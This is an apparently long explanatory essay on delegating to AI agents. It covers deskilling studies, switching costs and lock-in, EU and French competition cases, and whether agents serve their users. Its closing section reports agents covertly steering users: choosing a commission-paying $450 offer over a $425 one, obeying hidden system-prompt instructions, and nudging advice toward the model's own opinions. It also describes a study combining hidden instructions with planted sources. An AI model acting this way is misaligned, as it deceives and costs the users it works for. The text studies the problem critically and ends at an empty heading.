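Planted errors can show how well a user checks an agent's work now, but she may get worse at checking as she delegates more. Deskilling means losing the ability to do or judge a task by no longer practising it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

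Losing a skill to delegation can mean three things, and each needs different evidence. A doctor may lose a skill she once had. A trainee who has always had an agent may never learn it. Someone who still has the skill may no longer want to decide for herself.

### The deskilling loop

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes most of the mechanism by which people lose skills they delegate, using the case of operators who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation because something has already gone wrong, but an operator who only watches gets little practice. Bainbridge warned that after years of monitoring, an experienced operator may control the process like a novice, making it swing around the target instead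 of bringing it smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments.

Judgement suffers too, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing changes. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also worried that the supervisors of her day, who had once run the plants by hand, were relying on skills that their successors would never acquire.

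Users of AI agents also choose, task by task, whether to delegate, so losing skill can lead them to delegate more and lose more skill. In the earlier example of a 60-minute task, delegating takes a practised user about 39 minutes on average if she checks for the best length of time. Suppose that after a year of delegating, she needs 90 minutes to do the task by hand and takes twice as long as before to find an error. Her best check now takes 28 minutes instead of 17, and she redoes failed work more slowly, so the delegated task takes about 60 minutes, as long as she needed by hand before she had an agent. She also lets errors through twice as often. But delegating now saves her 30 minutes over working by hand, up from 21, so she has more reason to delegate.

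Slower checking alone wouldn't cause this. If she could still do the task by hand in 60 minutes, delegating would save her only about six minutes, and she might go back to doing more herself. Slower checking leads to more delegation when she has also become slower at the task, or when she responds by skipping the check. An employee may well skip it if her firm bears most of the loss.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a similar loop mathematically. It compares a learner who can delegate to AI with the same learner without AI, starting from the same level of skill. Delegating can improve her performance at first, but after a certain time she does worse than she would have without AI. She may settle into permanent reliance and low skill, or she may still become highly skilled, though less directly than through practice alone. The model can't show how common either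 outcome is. The permanently reliant learner ends up behind because practice would have made her better than she is with AI's help. This will be true of fewer tasks as agents improve.

### Losing a skill once held

Some of the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

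A drop this large would matter to patients, because finding more adenomas reduces the risk of later cancer. But the researchers did not assign anyone to AI at random, so the patients, the season or other conditions at the centres may have differed between the two periods. The review found no other study that directly measured whether clinicians did worse without AI after using it.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced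 doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

These results don't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The less experienced doctors did their final colonoscopies an average of about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. AI also did little for the experienced doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

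The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once people work without AI. That would be reassuring for someone who gives up her agent, but less so for someone who uses it every day and has to manage without it for an afternoon, because her situation is closer to the Polish doctors'.

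Researchers could test whether AI causes experienced people to lose skill by randomly assigning some to work with it for months and others to work without it, then testing everyone unaided, but neither colonoscopy study did this.

### Never learning it

Randomised trials have shown that AI can reduce what people learn from a task. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, and had not been significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill programmers would also need to check an agent's code. The group without AI probably did better on these questions because they had met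 more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who simply had it write the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked about the result scored 86%. But these groups are small, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the most curious may have learned more whichever method they used. The trial shows that access to the assistant reduced learning, but it doesn't show that a particular way of using it prevents the loss.

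Shen and Tamkin expected agents to damage people's skills more than chatbots do, because people think about a task while they compose questions. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The students then answered questions about their own code without looking at it. Finally, they all had to add features with only the chatbot to help.

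People who used the agent built a more accurate game in less time than those who used the chatbot, but they understood it much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large effect. The agent users did only slightly better at adding features, and that was because they started with better code. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the chatbot users did better.

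Reviewing the agent's edits didn't fully make up for not writing the code. Students who accepted edits file by file understood their code better than those who accepted them all automatically, but less well than the average chatbot user. Many agent users knew they understood less but still preferred the agent. One student rarely reviewed its changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

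This is the trial most relevant to delegation, but it measured how well students understood one program just after building it, not whether they had become worse programmers. It also compared an agent with a weaker kind of AI help, so it can't show how either group would have done without AI.

Other results are more encouraging. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that beginners who trained with a code generator later worked without it as well as beginners who had trained without one, and did slightly but not significantly better a week later. They had to modify code by hand during training, so they still got some practice. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective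 and included only six doctors.

Whether people lose skills can depend on how the tool is designed. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school maths students. A chatbot that could supply answers raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then did 17% worse in an exam without AI than students who never had access to it. A tutor designed to make students work through the problems raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam scores. Most people delegate to an agent to avoid working through the problem, so everyday delegation is closer to using the chatbot.

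These trials were short, and longer records can't establish cause and effect. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. People whose records suggested that they were using AI in place of practice improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of elite competitions. AI may have held the others back, or people who were already losing interest may have used it more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but don't measure what they learn. It does not conclude that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

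### Losing the willingness to decide

People who delegate to AI can also give up sooner on problems they are able to solve. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. Some participants had an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that they then solved 57% of fraction problems on their own, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. They also gave up on more problems. They probably hadn't forgotten how fractions work in so short a time. Liu suggests that they had come to expect immediate answers. Annoyance at suddenly losing the assistant may also have contributed, and the trials can't show how long the effect lasts.

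More personal decisions are harder to study by experiment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

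In some of these, users asked for romantic messages over 50 or 100 exchanges and appeared to send them almost unchanged. The assistant supplied the wording and emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before replying. Some users later regretted sending messages it had drafted, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". Yet users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why.

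This study shows that some people hand over decisions they may later wish they had made themselves. It doesn't show that AI made them less able or willing to decide, because people who were already unsure of themselves may ask for more help. The researchers could usually see only what people wrote to Claude, not what they did next. They also studied a chatbot, whose users have to copy and send the messages it drafts. An agent with access to a user's account could send a reply the user hasn't read.

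### Can dependence make a person freer?

Losing a skill doesn't always make someone less free. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) treat autonomy as the ability to make decisions and act on one's own values. They argue that people often give up some autonomy in one task to gain more control over their larger goals. A programmer who can no longer write certain code unaided may not have lost anything important if she can build more with AI. Sharma and colleagues give the example of losing the ability to navigate by the stars but gaining GPS. One of Balepur and colleagues' students asked, "What's the point of learning all this", when AI could build the website.

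The 60-minute task shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose the user now needs 90 minutes to do the task by hand but still finds errors as quickly as ever. Delegating takes her about 44 minutes on average, compared with the 60 she needed alone when she was in practice. She still comes out ahead unless the agent is unavailable for more than about a third of her tasks. For routine work, then, the occasional outage is a poor reason to keep every skill. But if she also gets worse at judging the agent's work and takes twice as long to find errors, she gains nothing, even if the agent is always available.

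Some interruptions also do more harm than the average one. A pilot can't postpone flying the plane the way a user can postpone a report until her agent is back. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over a half-finished job from an agent also lacks that knowledge, however skilled she is. If the provider withdraws the agent for good, a user whose skills have declined will work more slowly until she relearns the task. That prospect also makes it harder for her to leave a provider she dislikes.

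The argument is weakest when nobody can spot the errors. A driver with a faulty GPS will usually find out when she arrives at the wrong place. Radiologists learn to recognise when an MRI scan is going wrong, for example because the patient is breathing. Buijsman and colleagues point out that AI systems rarely give such warnings, so users don't know when to stop relying on them. They also cite an experiment in which people classified medical images with a biased AI's help. These people made more errors than those who had worked without it, even after the researchers took the AI away. Users who learn an agent's mistakes can't be relied on to correct them.

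*Reframing AI Loss of Control* considers delegation harmless when the delegate is reliable and the person needs the lost skill in only a few important situations. For most people, delegating navigation by the stars meets both conditions. Delegating decisions about what to say to a partner fails the test, because a person needs that judgement throughout her life and no one else can check whether the answer reflects what she wants. Buijsman and colleagues likewise think that losing control over one's decisions and values is much more serious than losing the ability to code or do mental arithmetic.

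### Keeping the skills that matter

As her main remedy, Bainbridge suggested that operators practise by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by training on a simulator if that was impractical. Google DeepMind researchers have proposed similarly that AI agents occasionally give people work the agents could do themselves, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*. In the 60-minute example, a practised user who did one task in ten by hand would add about two minutes to her average. That small increase is worthwhile if it prevents the decline to 60 minutes, but none of the studies above measured how much practice is enough.

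Practice should include errors, because Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that people learn to debug by running into errors and fixing them. A user who practises only on easy tasks may not get better at checking. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted simulator training to teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. She also warned against making the automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting errors in an agent's work could also make users stop trusting the agent, unless they knew the errors were tests.

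Another remedy is to give people a whole task instead of asking them to correct the AI. Buijsman and colleagues describe a breast-screening trial that replaced one of the usual two radiologists with an AI. The remaining radiologist and the AI examined the images independently, and either could send the patient for further tests. This arrangement saved work, detected more cancers and let the radiologist keep practising. The approach would be harder to use with an agent, because a user who does the whole task herself saves no time. She could still do parts of a job this way, such as choosing a shortlist of flights before she sees the agent's.

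Providers could also design agents that keep users thinking. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people delegated less to an AI assistant when they received feedback encouraging them to reflect on their own thinking. Balepur and colleagues propose that agents respond to a lazily copied request by asking the user to review her code and rewrite the request in technical terms. But their students preferred the agent that understood the task for them, and Claude's users rated highly some of the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues. Providers that train agents to maximise immediate approval may therefore make deskilling worse.

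Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, made an early attempt to measure whether assistants support people's agency, which they define as the capacity to shape one's future by acting. They used a language model to write 3,000 messages from imaginary users, 500 for each of six kinds of behaviour. Another model then scored the replies of 20 AI models. The average scores were low:

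| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Asking for information that the request leaves out | 12.8% |
| Encouraging learning | Guiding the user towards an answer without giving it away | 30.5% |
| Correcting misinformation | Pointing out a false statement in the user's message | 30.7% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Declining to act as a partner or professional adviser | 37.2% |
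| Deferring important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 38.7% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Respecting the user's unusual values | 41.6% |

In one test of learning, a statistics student asked for help understanding a result without being told the explanation. One version of Claude earned full marks by asking guiding questions and suggesting an experiment, while another explained the result outright and scored zero. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values, so a single score for "agency" would hide important differences.

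Some of these standards are open to dispute. A user who has thought hard about a job offer and asks for a verdict might reasonably want one, but a model loses marks for giving it. People also disagree about what good teaching looks like. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, the scoring model's overall agreement with their average ratings was moderate (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but its agreement on encouraging learning was poor (0.29).

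The benchmark is even less informative about agents. It scores single chat replies from models that are now old, and its tests of learning involve users who have asked to be taught, not users who want a task done for them. It also doesn't test what users can do on their own afterwards, so an agent could do well on all six measures while someone who delegated her accounts to it forgot how to read a balance sheet.

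## How hard is it to change provider?

Someone who can no longer do a task unaided needs an agent, but not necessarily her current one. Whether she can realistically leave depends on her switching costs, meaning what she would lose or have to redo if she changed provider. She is locked in if these costs keep her with a provider she would otherwise leave.

### What she would leave behind

After a year, the traveller's agent may have learned that she hates early flights and that her firm won't pay for expensive hotels. A new agent would have to learn this from scratch. France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined such losses in *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026*, an advisory opinion on the market for AI agents. It found that consumers who switch lose their conversation history and their "project" spaces, which hold standing instructions for a piece of work. Firms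 that switch may be less productive for a while, and they have to retrain staff and connect the new agent to their existing software. Some firms have signed contracts that run for several years.

The traveller would also have to log in to each connected account again and decide what the new agent may do there. Any detailed instructions she has written may not work as well on a different model. Many of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested had trouble when someone merely reworded a request, so a firm that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model can't assume that another will follow them the same way.

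She would also lose the benefit of knowing her agent. Suppose the old and new agents both fail on one in fifty 60-minute tasks, but she doesn't yet know this about the new one and checks its work as if it failed one time in five. By the earlier figures, each task then takes her 24 minutes instead of 18. If she needs 50 tasks to become confident in the new agent, the extra checking takes five hours.

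Defaults discourage people from trying a rival. Google can preinstall Gemini on Android phones, which more than seven in ten smartphone owners in France use. Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta builds its assistant into WhatsApp, which has three billion users. In an earlier case about Android, the European Commission concluded that preinstallation makes users less likely to download competing apps, according to comments to the French authority by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE).

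A built-in agent may also work better than a rival with an equally good model. Microsoft offers competitors several technical routes into its products, but companies told the French authority that the built-in agent often has more direct access to a user's documents, calendar and messages. A user who moves to an outside agent may therefore get worse service even after setting it up.

### How the cost of leaving affects the price

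Suppose the traveller's agent costs $20 a month, and an equally good rival costs the same. She would need two hours to reconnect her accounts to the rival, plus 15 minutes of re-explaining for each month she has used the old agent. If she values her time at $20 an hour, leaving after t months costs her 40 + 5t dollars.

If she expects to use an agent for another year, she should leave only when her provider charges more than its rival by at least

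(40 + 5t) / 12 dollars a month.

| Months of use | Cost of leaving | Monthly price at which leaving pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45 | $23.75 |
| 6 | $70 | $25.83 |
| 12 | $100 | $28.33 |
| 24 | $160 | $33.33 |

The provider can also take advantage of this without raising the price. After a year, it could tighten her usage limits or steer her towards more expensive products, and she would still be better off staying as long as these changes cost her less than $8.33 a month.

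Leaving a provider won't keep getting harder forever, because a user's old preferences go out of date. A rival could also offer a user $100 of credit to move. And if a provider charges everyone the same price, raising it would drive away new customers, who have nothing to lose by choosing the rival. The need to attract new customers restrains providers most while the market is growing quickly, so low prices today are weak evidence that users will be able to resist higher ones later.

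### When the provider changes the terms

Providers already change what they supply without users' agreement. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers after many complained. Later that month, Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers. Its switch to auto mode in Claude Code a year later probably made most users safer, but also shows that a provider can decide who or what approves an agent's actions unless the user intervenes.

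A small company that builds an agent on someone else's model is also exposed to such changes. According to the French authority, such a company depends most on the model's maker when it uses the model over the internet through an API, a connection that lets one program communicate with another. The maker then controls updates and performance and can raise the price. If the model develops a fault, the company can't repair it.

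The model's maker may also compete with the companies it supplies. *AI Neutrality* (2026) points out that OpenAI, for example, sells its own applications while supplying models for other companies' applications. It recommends a neutrality requirement for such suppliers, similar to the net neutrality rules once proposed for broadband providers. Without one, a user who leaves OpenAI's agent for a smaller company's may still depend on OpenAI.

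Governments can also cut off a model. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict non-American users' access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Foreign customers needed a replacement at short notice, even though Anthropic hadn't chosen to withdraw the models. The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later.

Firms can reduce this risk by using several models. Amazon says that Veolia, a French environmental services company, uses almost all the models available through its Bedrock cloud service. This fits Nadella's view that corporate buyers insist on more than one supplier. A private user can keep a second subscription, but she would have to pay for it and teach her preferences to a second agent.

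### Easy to enter, hard to grow

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the worldwide AI agent sector in May 2026, according to the French authority. It found that starting an agent company is fairly easy, because a newcomer can rent a model or use an open-weight one instead of training its own. Growing is harder, because the newcomer has to reach users without having its own operating system or office suite, obtain good data, and pay for computing power each time someone uses the agent.

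Some companies have managed this. OpenAI benefited from being first, and Anthropic reached customers through partnerships, programming tools and several cloud services. Unlike social networks, agents don't seem to have direct network effects, where one person gains immediately when another joins the same service. But the authority found indirect effects. Heavy use provides data that can improve the agent, and a large user base attracts software developers and advertisers, who may make it more useful.

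The anti-monopoly campaign group Open Markets Institute is more worried. Its November report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, warns that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. Colville explains its argument that providers in a competitive market have reason to treat users well, because dissatisfied users can leave. If users become locked in, a dominant provider could charge shops excessive commissions, favour its partners and use personal data to set individual prices.

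This is a plausible account of what a dominant provider could do, but the evidence that Google or Microsoft will become dominant through their existing products is mixed. Both can easily reach people through those products, but those people may not stay with Gemini or Copilot. Two of the three leading companies rose without such products.

ICLE argues in *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* that if established technology companies could simply transfer their dominance to AI, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not have grown so large. It also notes that investors keep funding new companies and that different applications may suit different providers. So AI might weaken today's gatekeepers instead of protecting them.

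But this doesn't mean users can easily leave OpenAI or Anthropic. The share of people in France using generative AI services grew fivefold between July 2024 and April 2026. When a market grows this fast, a new company can attract millions of first-time users without persuading anyone to give up another agent. ICLE therefore provides good evidence that newcomers could enter the market, but only weak evidence about what happens to their customers afterwards.

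### The WhatsApp case

The European Commission is investigating whether Meta used its control of WhatsApp to keep out rival assistants. Until January 2026, people could use ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp, according to *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026). In October 2025, Meta had announced new terms that excluded companies whose main service was an AI assistant. Other businesses, such as a travel agency, could still use AI to answer their customers, and Meta's own assistant stayed on WhatsApp.

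After the Commission objected, Meta offered rivals paid access in March and a free month in May (Morningstar, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). On 9 June, the Commission still ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends or until June 2029. Meta faces fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

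The order is an interim measure, which the Commission uses to prevent lasting harm before it reaches a final decision. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* reports that this was only the second such order under the EU's current antitrust regulation, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. The Commission reasoned that if small companies lost access to WhatsApp at this stage, competition might not recover.

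Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for. It had also argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that general-purpose chatbots placed technical demands on the service, and that the fee gave them meaningful access. The Commission rejected these arguments in its full decision, which MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises.

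Meta's complaint has some merit in the case of ChatGPT, which people can also reach through its own app and website. It has less merit for Luzia and Poke. ICLE includes them among the smaller providers without their own distribution channels, so they would lose most from a ban. But if the order stands, it will protect both kinds of company.

The order also leaves Meta's assistant with the advantage of being the default. Italy's competition authority began a separate investigation into this advantage in July 2025. It found that Meta had put its assistant in WhatsApp's search bar, where users couldn't remove it, and that they had to open a separate chat to use a competitor's. A rival assistant can therefore have full access to WhatsApp and still be harder to use.

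A platform that has never admitted rivals may avoid this kind of scrutiny altogether, according to an analysis that Claw Times summarises. Meta attracted attention partly because it withdrew access that others already had. Shops and airlines that refuse agents from the start raise different legal questions.

### Do the EU's rules already fit?

The WhatsApp case relies on ordinary competition law, under which the Commission investigates a company's conduct after the fact. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets obligations in advance for large companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. These obligations apply to listed services such as operating systems, search engines and virtual assistants.

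Bostoen and Krämer's report for the think tank CERRE, *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* (2025), found the EU's Digital Markets Act "surprisingly well-suited" to stopping gatekeepers from shutting out rival agents in the near term. A gatekeeper that controls a phone's operating system must let users uninstall its own agent unless the phone needs it to function. It must also give outside agents the same access to the phone's hardware and software features as its own. Bostoen and Krämer add that in some cases it must show users a screen for choosing between agents.

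The Commission is already applying some of these rules. It has opened proceedings to ensure that outside AI services can use the same Android features as Google's own. In April, it proposed including AI chatbots among the services allowed to receive Google's search data. These measures would help new agents compete on Android phones, but they wouldn't transfer what a user has taught her old agent.

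It is less clear whether the DMA covers an independent agent that becomes a gatekeeper itself. Bostoen and Krämer think the Commission could treat agents as virtual assistants, a category lawmakers wrote with voice assistants in mind. They acknowledge legal doubts about whether the definition fits more autonomous systems and who would count as an agent's business users. ICLE notes that if agents don't fit any existing category, the DMA won't apply to a company such as OpenAI just because of its agent, however large it becomes.

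ICLE doesn't want the EU simply to add agents to the list. It argues that nobody yet knows which designs or business models will last, and that rules written for today's products could stop developers from trying better ones. Regulators might also mistake a temporary lead for lasting power. But it accepts that if the EU waits, new gatekeepers could become hard to dislodge. The Commission concluded in its first review that the DMA doesn't need amending for now.

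The objection to early rules is strongest when the rules require regulators to predict which companies will dominate. Requiring companies to let users take their data with them does not depend on such a prediction, but it could still do harm if it forced every company to store memories in the same format, since developers are still working out how agents should remember things.

### What can a user move today?

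In its English summary, *AI agents*, the French authority recommends that users be able to change agents "without significant loss of information or functionality". Current tools fall well short of this.

| What she has built up | What she can move | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Stored facts and preferences | A written summary from the old agent | The summary may be incomplete |
| Past conversations and projects | Text she has saved or can copy | The new agent may not use it in the same way |
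| Connected accounts | Her accounts stay with the shops, banks and apps | She must grant access again, and some platforms may refuse |
| Instructions and workflows | The wording | She must test it on the new model |
| Knowledge of the agent's reliability | General checking habits | She must learn which tasks the new agent fails |

Anthropic began promoting a memory import tool in March 2026. Claude supplies a prompt, which the user pastes into her old agent. The old agent replies with the information it has about her, and she pastes that reply into Claude. Google has offered a similar feature for Gemini in France since the spring.

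These tools help, but they depend on the old provider's cooperation. The French authority warns that a provider could instruct its agent to refuse such requests. The tools are also designed for people who switch agents completely. If someone uses two agents side by side, a preference she later teaches one won't reach the other.

In the earlier example, a tool that halved the explaining the traveller had to do would cut the cost of leaving after a year from $100 to $70. Her provider could then charge up to $5.83 a month more than its rival, instead of $8.33, before leaving made sense. Even a perfect memory transfer would leave the $40 cost of reconnecting her accounts.

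A shared protocol such as the Model Context Protocol could make it easier to connect a new provider's agent to a user's services. But *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) argues that platforms must also give agents permission to read a user's data in services such as Gmail and Slack, and permission to write, so that they can send an email or add an appointment. A shared protocol is of little use if a platform gives these permissions only to its own agent.

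Technical obstacles exist even when a platform is willing to allow outside access. The protocol's specification changes often, and one respondent told the French authority that the problem of passing permissions safely from a user to an agent is still unsolved. A company that limits outside access may therefore have a genuine security reason as well as a commercial one. Regulators could test this by asking whether the company's own agent has to meet the same security requirements.

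People who host their own agents, as Kurian does, can take more with them when they change provider, because they already have the agent's instructions and don't need a provider to export them. They can also choose an open-weight model, although the French authority doubts that such models will always keep up with the best.

But they take on security work that a provider would otherwise do. Claw Times reports that researchers found 341 OpenClaw add-ons designed to steal users' data.

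### Do people actually switch?

There is little public evidence about how many people change their main agent. One respondent told the French authority that consumers can change easily and that many use several agents at once. The authority also found that using several is common, partly because most providers offer a free version and some agents specialise. This gives users some protection because they can compare services before committing to one.

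People who use two agents may still be unable to replace one with the other. Someone might ask ChatGPT and Gemini the same question every day, while only one of them has access to her email and travel preferences. As agents do more tasks like handling email and arranging trips, people may settle on one agent, and using several chatbots may then be weaker evidence that they can change provider.

Low switching rates would be hard to interpret, because users may stay either because they are satisfied or because leaving is too hard. Researchers could learn more from what users do after an unwelcome change, such as a price rise or a tighter limit. If stored history keeps people from leaving, those with longer histories should leave less often than newer users who dislike the change just as much. If losing that history was a major obstacle, departures should also have risen after the import tools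 arrived, especially among long-standing users. Providers have the records to check this.

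## Whose interests does an agent serve?

Being unable to leave an agent matters less to a user if the agent serves her interests. But an agent may also reflect the aims of developers, platforms and advertisers, which Stocker and Lehr (2025) call "shadow principals" in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. Their influence, which the user might never discover, would lower α in Aghion and Tirole's model, where α measures how far the agent's interests coincide with the user's.

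### A purchase with a commission

Riedl and Desai (2025) give an example in *AI Agents and the Law*. A user tells her agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and chooses the $450 offer because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The user sees a purchase $50 under her limit and has no reason to suspect there was a cheaper offer.

Suppose the deal pays the provider a 10% commission and the other seller pays nothing. The provider earns $45 and the user loses $25. The agent could choose this deal while still giving her interests some weight. If it scores each offer as the price minus w times the commission and picks the lowest score, the more expensive offer wins once w is above 25/45, or about 0.56. At that point, a dollar for the provider counts a little more than half as much as a dollar for the user. If w is only 0.1, the more expensive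 offer wins when the price gap is less than $4.50. She would almost certainly never notice such a small bias, but a provider with millions of users could earn a lot from it.

The bias comes mainly from differences in commission rates. If both sellers paid 10%, the provider would earn only $2.50 more from the more expensive offer, and the agent would choose it only if w were above 10. Charging all sellers the same rate would therefore remove most of the bias, although sellers might raise their prices to cover the commission.

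An approval screen would show her only the $450 offer. If she found the $425 offer a week later, she couldn't tell whether the agent had passed over it, failed to find it, or searched before it appeared.

### How a provider can shape the choice

A provider can give a model preferences through training, perhaps without meaning to. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on questions with no correct answer, such as whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake. The study made each model pick a side, then asked it to advise a user who leaned one way. It found that models covertly steered their advice towards their own opinions. Nobody had paid for those opinions, but a company could also train a model to prefer its products, which would leave no written instruction for anyone to discover.

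A company can more easily steer an agent by adding an instruction to the system prompt, a hidden text that most AI products put ahead of the user's messages. Developers generally train models to give priority to the model maker's rules, then to those of the company running the product, and then to the user's. A hidden line may therefore override a user's request for the cheapest flight. *The Illusion of Choice* combined hidden instructions with planted sources in an artificial decision task. The manipulation reduced accuracy by up to 50 percentage points among people who used the system for advice, and by up to 28 points among AI agents that made the decisions themselves.

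The provider also influences which offers the agent compares. A search engine shows a page of results, but an agent may present only one or two. France's Autorité de la concurrence warns that this gives providers more power over where customers go, and that partnerships or advertising could affect the answers. An agent can also steer a user through the questions it asks her. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this method in a simulation. For example, an agent that asks a traveller about legroom but not her budget will tend to find her a more expensive flight.

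### Platform agents and agent advocates

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect most early agents to be "platform agents", which a company controls and designs to serve its own interests. They compare intermediaries by whether each one represents one side or goes between two, whose interests it advances, and how far it determines what the two sides can do. A lawyer, for example, represents a client and works for the client's benefit, while Amazon goes between buyers and sellers, takes a share, and sets the terms on which they meet.

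A platform agent would do the same with far more knowledge of each user. People can now bypass a platform by doing their own research or dealing directly with a seller, but they would do this less if an agent handled their everyday purchases. Kapoor and colleagues think this outcome is likely because large platforms already have the users, the data and large AI investments to recoup. They can also buy or undercut challengers, and some challengers, including OpenAI, want to become platforms themselves.

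An "agent advocate" would act only for its user. It could run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, browse shops without showing her advertisements, and block tracking. To make such agents practical, Kapoor and colleagues call for public access to computing power and to models that platforms don't own, open standards for safety and interoperability, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

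Kurian's home-built system, which runs on OpenClaw, comes close to this ideal. But running an agent at home removes the provider's hidden instructions, not the preferences the model acquired in training, and shops still choose which rankings the agent sees. A user's control over her agent also does not guarantee that it will serve her interests, because an attacker could hijack it. A rented agent could serve her well if its provider earned money only from subscribers.

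Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, which presents a June 2026 report by Sally Hubbard, similarly argues that lawmakers should ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when an agent works for a corporation. Hubbard asks how a traveler buying an airline ticket could know that their agent hadn't charged them more and taken a cut. The agent might have more information than the airline about what the traveler is willing to pay.

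Hubbard treats loyalty as a separate question from alignment, which means getting AI to do what humans intend. Riedl and Desai also separate the two. In their example, a user paid $25 too much even though the agent could seem helpful, honest and harmless, the standards developers commonly train models to meet. The agent completed the task, said nothing false and did nothing dangerous.

### Do models steer users when told to?

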